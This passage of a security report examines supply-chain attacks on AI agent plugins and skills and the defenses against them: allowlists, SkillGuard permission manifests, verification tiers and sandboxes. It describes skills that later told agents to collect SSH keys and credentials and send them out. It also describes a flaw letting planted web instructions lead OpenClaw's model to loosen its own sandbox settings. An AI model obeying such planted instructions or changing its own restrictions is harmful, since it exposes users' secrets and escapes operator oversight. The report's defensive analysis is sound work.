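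Cursor's *Security notice* gives the period as about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. The extension tried to set up a permanent back door through SSH, the usual way to log in to a computer remotely. This failed on most machines because the malicious code had mistakes and the extension lacked administrator rights. But it still added the attacker's key, sent details of the machine to the attacker and installed background scripts that could keep running after the user removed the extension.

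If anything, a prompt about the source would have made matters worse. Rojas (2026) points out in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the tampered copies carried Anthropic's real extension identifier. They also came from the editor's own marketplace. A dialog naming Anthropic as the publisher would have reassured users, and nothing on their screens would have contradicted it. Some users also got the tampered copy as an update to an extension they already had, so they hadn't chosen a plugin that day.

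Open VSX never had the malware, and Microsoft said its own marketplace and Anthropic's npm package were unaffected. Comparing the malicious copy with the one on Open VSX would have exposed the tampering. A signature from Anthropic would have too, if the editor had checked it on the user's machine.

Pinning the version number wouldn't have helped, because the attacker changed the files without changing the number. A one-day wait for new releases might have helped, since Cursor removed the tampered copies within 11 hours. But the attacker also replaced 2.1.312, an older version, and a wait counted from its release date might already have ended.

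In its first notice, Cursor named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. It later added 2.1.312, but users of that version who had read the first notice could reasonably have concluded that they were safe.

Afterwards, Cursor replaced its credentials, restricted where they could be used and rebuilt the extension marketplace. It also confirmed that every other extension there was authentic. Its list of completed measures doesn't include having the editor verify extensions against the publisher's own signature, which would protect users if someone got into the cache again.

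OpenClaw's official plugins would be an attractive target for the same attack, because a user who installed a tampered one wouldn't be asked to confirm the installation. OpenClaw's hash check would help only if the attacker couldn't also replace the hash.

A publisher's signature also has limits, because an attacker may get into the publisher's systems instead. Trent recounts a case that the security company Mandiant reported in September. An attacker took over a coding assistant's session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. The attacker then released a worm, a self-copying program, that spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories. It also poisoned a package published under the company's name and caused a second infection. Users who checked that package's publisher would have found the right one, and the signature could also have been valid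 if the company's build system had signed the package.

### Harmless when people installed it

Zenity Labs found cloned skills on skills.sh that turned malicious in July, after people had installed them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how the attackers added instructions for the user's agent to gather SSH keys, cloud and database passwords and other credentials and send them off. The attackers didn't need a stolen credential or a missing hash check to do this.

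Suppose Ruben had installed one of these skills on 8 July. A scanner would have correctly passed it, and he would have found nothing wrong even if he had read every line. Any source warning would have looked the same on 12 July, after the change, but a colleague who installed the skill that day would have got the malicious version, which by then ranked higher. Ruben would have got it too the next time he updated.

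Zenity Labs also found hundreds of package names that someone had registered and left empty, apparently for later attacks. An empty package passes any scan because it has no code to check. A registry could exclude the time a name spent empty from the package's history, so that a year-old name that received its first code this morning would look new.

Microsoft and Vercel, the web-hosting company that owns skills.sh, removed the skills that Zenity Labs reported. Copies on users' machines stayed there, and Zenity Labs warned people to delete them by hand. Cursor, by contrast, could identify the users who might have received the tampered extension and contacted them. A registry that keeps no record of who installed a skill can't warn those users after removing it.

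Song and colleagues point out that two common commands for launching MCP servers download the server again each time it starts, so a user may run code that differs from what they approved without reinstalling anything. The protocol also lets a server change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them. The researchers told their 20 participants which servers in the mock catalogue were malicious and asked how each attack worked. Only one participant correctly explained the server that was meant to turn harmful later.

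Red Hat calls trust in plugins transitive. A skill may invoke a command that calls a script, which may contact an MCP server. A change to any of these can make the whole plugin harmful, though users, in Red Hat's words, only "consented to an install".

### What the reach figures count

Several of these cases became known through large numbers, and the numbers count quite different things.

| Case | Reported figure | What it counts |
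|---|---|---|
| Plugins under official prefixes | 23 | Plugins, however many people installed them |
| AIR's test skill | About 26,000 agents | Agents that AIR says its harmless test reached |
| Plugin4Shell | "Millions of agents" | Agents exposed to the flaw, according to AIR's headline |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | At most 5,000 users | People who requested the affected cached versions that day |
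| Cloned skills on skills.sh | More than 1.7 million | Installs of one family of skills, including repeats |
| Package published by Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems | Machines that downloaded and ran it |

The 15 machines are the most direct evidence of harm, because the code ran on them. Cursor's figure of 5,000 is a useful upper limit, though many of those may not have received a working back door. AIR's 26,000 partly reflects how well an Instagram ad worked. It is also AIR's own count, and the company sells protection against this kind of skill. The millions in its Plugin4Shell headline are people whom the owner of a plugin they used could have attacked.

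Install counters can also be tampered with. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw* summarises research by the security company Silverfort, which found that ClawHub's download counter lacked proper controls on who could increase it and how often, so an attacker could push a skill to the top of the rankings. OpenClaw's security team fixed this within 24 hours. Until then, people choosing a skill had no way to tell whether a high count came from real users or a script.

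### What a trust tier can vouch for

A registry's assurances cover only what it controls and has checked. ClawHub can show users which account uploaded a release, whether its scanners detected anything harmful in the files and whether a moderator has withdrawn it. These checks don't cover the author's next release or a web page that a skill will read later. If someone gets into the registry's storage, as happened at Cursor, even the listed publisher may be false.

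Users don't see these limits when an installer continues without a warning. The absence of a warning is evidence of safety only if malicious plugins are more likely than safe ones to trigger it. OpenClaw's source check passes every plugin from ClawHub, so a user who sees no warning has learned nothing about whether that plugin is malicious.

A content scan does reduce the risk, as long as attackers haven't tested their skills against the scanner first. The better of the two imagined scanners would pass about 97,257 of the 98,380 skills without a warning, including 16 malicious ones. The chance that an unflagged skill is malicious would then be about one in 6,100, compared with one in 627 before the scan.

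On screen, though, both cases look the same, because the install goes ahead. People may well assume somebody has done the more useful check. Four in five participants in Song and colleagues' study thought platforms should act as gatekeepers, and at least 14 of the 20 said things like star ratings, verified icons and security assurances could increase their trust and make them less watchful. The group was small, but their answers describe the mistake that Glama's "safe to use" label invited.

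This is why a missing warning can mislead users more than a weak one. Most people will probably click through OpenClaw's warning about tide-table, but Ruben can at least learn from it that nobody has vouched for the repository, and he might inspect it. If he had installed `@openclaw/security-gate` in June, he would have thought someone had already inspected it. He would also have been slower to suspect the plugin if his passwords had leaked a month later.

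OpenClaw could show the information it has about a plugin in a line that needs no answer, such as "Published by an account unconnected to OpenClaw. ClawHub scanned this version yesterday and found nothing." This would be better than adding a source prompt to every ClawHub install, which people would soon learn to ignore. For `security-gate`, the first sentence of that example would have contradicted the plugin's name. A similar line in Cursor on 29 October would have named Anthropic as the publisher, because Cursor had no information yet that someone had changed the files.

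## What limits the damage when the user says yes to the wrong plugin?

Even an accurate notice about a plugin's origin leaves the decision to the user, who will sometimes get it wrong. Other safeguards don't depend on that decision. An administrator can forbid the install, or the agent's software can restrict what the plugin does while it runs. These measures also interfere with legitimate plugins, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

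### Rules that somebody else sets

Ruben's employer could keep a list of approved plugins and have OpenClaw's install policy block everything else. According to OpenClaw, the policy covers skills as well as plugins unless the administrator narrows it. If it blocks one plugin during a bulk update, the others still update. But OpenClaw doesn't run the policy when the Gateway starts, so a new ban won't stop a plugin that is already on the laptop. The administrator has to disable or remove the plugin separately.

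A policy program could also decide by running a scanner, but that is less dependable than a list. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection tools and found that the best one for skills caught 98.4% of skills with malicious code but did far worse on malicious instructions.

An agent also shouldn't be able to change the rules that restrict it. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) records that before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw's model could change settings that only the operator was meant to control, including the sandbox policy and which plugins were enabled. Instructions planted in a web page might therefore have led the agent to loosen its own restrictions.

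OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* describes a related flaw in OpenClaw. It arose because the developers kept a list of settings the model couldn't change but didn't always add new settings to it. A list of settings the model *may* change would have been safer, because any setting they forgot to add would have stayed locked.

Claude Code's managed settings override a developer's own settings, except in a few cases where the developer's stricter value applies. On Macs and Windows, an administrator can store these settings where only administrators can change them. Windows also has a location that ordinary users can edit, which Anthropic calls "a convenience default rather than an enforcement channel".

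A company can still misconfigure these restrictions without noticing. According to Anthropic, if a company delivers managed settings in more than one way, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the settings in the others. Suppose an administrator restricts marketplaces in a file on every laptop, and a colleague later sends out a server policy that only sets a default model. The server policy ranks higher, so the marketplace restriction stops applying. Claude Code shows no warning, though its status page lists the skipped source. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read the laptop's file.

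Administrators can also control which MCP servers load. If the managed list is empty, Claude Code refuses to add new servers, and Anthropic notes that servers users had already configured stop loading at their next session. This should also stop the project-defined servers in TrustFall, but developers lose the servers they rely on.

These controls do little for individual users. GitHub applies its marketplace restrictions to people with Copilot Business or Enterprise licences, and Anthropic's server-delivered settings need a Team or Enterprise plan. If Ruben wrote a policy for his computer at home, he would have to judge which plugins to allow, which is what he was trying to avoid. An attacker who could talk him into an install could probably also talk him into changing the policy, whereas at work the decision belongs to someone who hasn't heard the attacker's story.

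### Permissions that something enforces

OpenClaw doesn't restrict native plugins to the capabilities they request, so its capability consent favours dishonest authors. Someone who writes a plugin to steal passwords can request only calendar access, and that request will look more modest than one from an honest author who lists everything the plugin uses. If OpenClaw enforced the list, the plugin couldn't read password files without requesting access to them, and the list would show the user what the plugin could do.

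OpenClaw has a policy feature that checks whether an agent's configuration meets the operator's requirements, such as having a sandbox switched on. According to OpenClaw, the feature doesn't enforce policy on tool calls at runtime.

The code editor Zed enforces limits on its extensions. Zed's *Extension Capabilities* describes controls on running commands, downloading files and installing npm packages. Users can restrict downloads to one website or one GitHub repository, and an extension that tries to exceed its limits gets an error. Zed warns that removing every capability will probably break many extensions.

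Zed's example settings start with everything allowed, so users get no protection until they change them. In one example, a user limits downloads to GitHub but still lets extensions run any command. A malicious extension could then use an ordinary download program to fetch its file from somewhere else, so the download limit does little unless commands are restricted too.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built a more detailed system for skills. It works through hooks that agents already provide, so it needs no changes to the agent itself:

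1. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it needs, such as reading files or posting to the web. An entry can allow an action, deny it or require confirmation, and it can set limits such as a single folder.
2. When a session starts, SkillGuard loads a set of default permissions. It adds a skill's permissions when the agent loads that skill.
3. Before each tool call, SkillGuard works out which permission the action needs and looks for an entry that covers it.
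4. If the action is a shell command, a second model reads the command and any scripts it refers to, and infers what they will do. SkillGuard checks those actions too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.
5. If an entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse. Allowing it for the session doesn't widen the entry's limits.

In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contained an extra instruction to run a supposed backup script that sent the document to an attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the manifest didn't include the permission it needed to post to the web.

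Pan and colleagues tested three agents on 50 cases. Each case had two versions, one with a malicious instruction that blended in and one with an obvious malicious instruction, for 100 attacks per agent. They measured the agents' ordinary work on the versions where the instruction blended in.

| Agent and model | Successful attacks without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard | Tasks completed without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
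|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 36 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 |
| Total | 108 of 300 | 58 of 300 | 108 of 124 | 100 of 124 |

SkillGuard stopped nearly half the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Codex gained the most, but it also accounted for all eight lost tasks, and its average run time rose from 190 to 365 seconds. Overall, the agents used about a quarter more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, with SkillGuard than without it.

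Some attacks needed only the skill's normal permissions. One used an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The skill was allowed to send email, so SkillGuard couldn't distinguish this from a message the user had asked for. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to particular sites, which would help only if the attacker uses a site that the honest skill doesn't.

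The manifests make the results look better than they would be against a malicious author. Two of the researchers wrote them from the safe version of each skill, before anyone added the attack. This fairly tests a skill that someone has tampered with, as long as the attacker leaves the original manifest unchanged. But an author who meant harm from the start would also write the manifest, and would include permission to post to the web.

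The sample is also smaller than the 50 cases suggest, since the manifests contain 171 entries at an average of 7.4 per skill, which implies only about 23 different skills. The researchers approved every request that a manifest declared, and they call their result a lower bound because real users would refuse some. But so few people read prompts that real users might not do much better.

SkillGuard also covers only what goes through the agent's tools, so it would miss a native plugin or a local MCP server that opened a file directly.

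### Fewer prompts for verified skills

Permissions that need confirmation bring back the problem of too many prompts. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes that the number of prompts depend on how thoroughly someone has checked the skill, and defines four levels.

| Level | What someone has done | When the agent asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every action that can't be undone |
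| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of powers | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents told to be destructive | As for "declared" |
| Formal | A program has proved that the skill stays within its list | As for "declared" |

If a skill sends 20 messages a day for Ruben, he gets 100 prompts in a working week while it is unverified. Once a reviewer has vouched for it, he gets none, as long as sending messages is on the list. A signature alone doesn't raise a skill's level, and any change to its content means verifying it again. Metere also rules out any switch that turns the checks off.

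This saves Ruben's attention for skills that nobody has checked, but it relies heavily on reviewers. A reviewer who misses a problem also removes the prompts that might have led Ruben to catch it.

The test for the third level compares a record of the irreversible actions that the agent's software approved and carried out with a record of the changes that actually happened to a set of files. Each change must match an approved action, and vice versa. Metere sketches a proof that a match rules out four kinds of fault, such as an action that bypassed approval. In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison caught every fault he planted and raised no false alarms.

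Metere planted exactly the faults that break the match, so those runs show that the comparison works as designed but don't establish that it catches malicious skills. He says it can miss harmful text written to an approved file, or data sent out by a route the log doesn't cover. Mira Holt's receipt-filer could pass if it sent its copies by such a route, because it doesn't alter the receipts. Metere calls the formal level aspirational. He also didn't test whether people make better decisions when they see fewer prompts, which is the main reason for having the levels.

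*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, a program that reads a skill's files before installation and extracts the commands, web addresses and code. From these it infers how much access the skill needs to eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the shell. It then compares this with the skill's declared access.

Bhardwaj proves that if SkillFortify finds no violation, the operations it extracted from a skill stay within the access the skill declares. The proof doesn't cover a command that the skill assembles while running, a web page it reads later or the way a model interprets its instructions. It therefore wouldn't cover AIR's test skill, which sent agents to a page that AIR could change. The proof would cover receipt-filer, which could still pass because it declares access to mail and the network and uses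 nothing else.

In tests on generated skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. But simple pattern matching found the same 250, so the score is weak evidence of the proof's value. The harmless skills were also easier to classify than real ones, which often run commands and use the network for legitimate reasons. Bhardwaj has specified a sandbox that would enforce the same limits while a skill runs, but hasn't built it.

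### What a sandbox can contain

A sandbox limits every program inside it, so it doesn't rely on an honest declaration from the plugin's author. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), the agent can write to only two folders, and the rest of the system is read-only. The agent can contact only the sites on a list. If it tries to contact another, NemoClaw blocks the connection and asks the operator whether to allow it.

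NVIDIA's *Which Tool Automatically Configures Security Policies for a Persistent OpenClaw Deployment?* (2026) names the Linux features that limit the damage. Landlock limits which files a program can use, seccomp limits which requests it can make to the operating system's kernel, and network namespaces give it a separate view of the network. These limits should also apply to native plugins, since OpenClaw itself runs under them.

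A useful plugin needs some of the same access a thief wants. A read-only file can still be copied, so secrets have to stay out of the sandbox. The plugin also needs to reach the internet. NemoClaw's default list of approved sites includes GitHub, npm and Telegram, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). Anyone can open an account on those services, so a malicious plugin might send stolen data to an attacker's account on one of them. If the plugin tries an unlisted site, the operator gets a prompt and may approve the connection just because the address contains a familiar term like "calendar-sync".

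Administrators can lock the lists of sites and readable folders that Claude Code's sandbox uses, so that developers can't add to them. This prevents hasty approvals, but someone has to keep the lists up to date or developers' tools will stop working.

A sandbox also can't control what happens inside an online account. If Ruben gives a plugin the credentials for his calendar, the plugin can change events on the provider's servers through a connection the sandbox is set to allow. The possible damage then depends on what those credentials permit. Credentials that can only read one calendar can't be used to delete its events or open his mail. Ruben can often limit the credentials this way when he connects the account, without an administrator.

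### One calendar plugin under four safeguards

Suppose Ruben sees a warning about the source of a plugin called week-planner and says yes to installing it. The plugin properly moves meetings that clash, but it also copies the SSH keys from his home folder, sends his whole calendar to its author and adds a false meeting with a link to a fake login page.

In the table, "enforced permissions" means a system that checks everything the plugin does. OpenClaw doesn't have one for native plugins.

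| | Warning alone | Allowlist | Enforced permissions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the keys | Works | Plugin never installs | Fails unless Ruben granted access to those files | Fails if the keys are outside the sandbox |
| Sending the calendar | Works | Plugin never installs | Fails if the permission covers only the calendar's own site | Fails unless the author uses a listed site or Ruben approves a new one |
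| Adding the false meeting | Works | Plugin never installs | Works | Works |
| Cost when a plugin is honest | A few seconds | A wait for someone to review it | Slower runs and some failed tasks | Set-up time, and features that need other files or sites |
| State of the evidence | Many studies of phones and browsers | A simple rule, though a flaw let some OpenClaw installs skip the policy in 2026 | One small evaluation, on skills | Established Linux features, but their value depends on the lists |

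The allowlist does best here because nobody at Ruben's company has approved week-planner. If a reviewer had approved it, the allowlist would stop none of the three. In the fake-publisher experiment, 61% of people installed the plugin after seeing an ordinary dialog. If 100 employees behaved the same way, 61 would install week-planner when a warning was the only protection. If a reviewer wrongly approved half of all malicious plugins, and every employee installed whatever the reviewer allowed, a malicious plugin would end up on an average of 50 laptops. So even a fairly poor reviewer could do better than the warning on average, but each mistake could affect the whole company.

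Enforced permissions and the sandbox protect the keys well, because a calendar plugin doesn't need them. The calendar is harder to protect, because the plugin has to read it. Permission to use the network would let week-planner send the calendar anywhere, but permission to contact only the calendar provider would stop it from sending a copy to the author's server.

Neither measure stops the false meeting, because Ruben installed the plugin to change his calendar. A prompt could help if it showed him the meeting and its link before the plugin added them. He can't judge a stranger's code at install time, but he may well notice a meeting he never planned. Under Metere's scheme, an unverified skill would have to ask before sending colleagues an invitation. The narrower approvals in *Options, Not Clicks* would also let him allow changes to existing meetings without allowing new ones.
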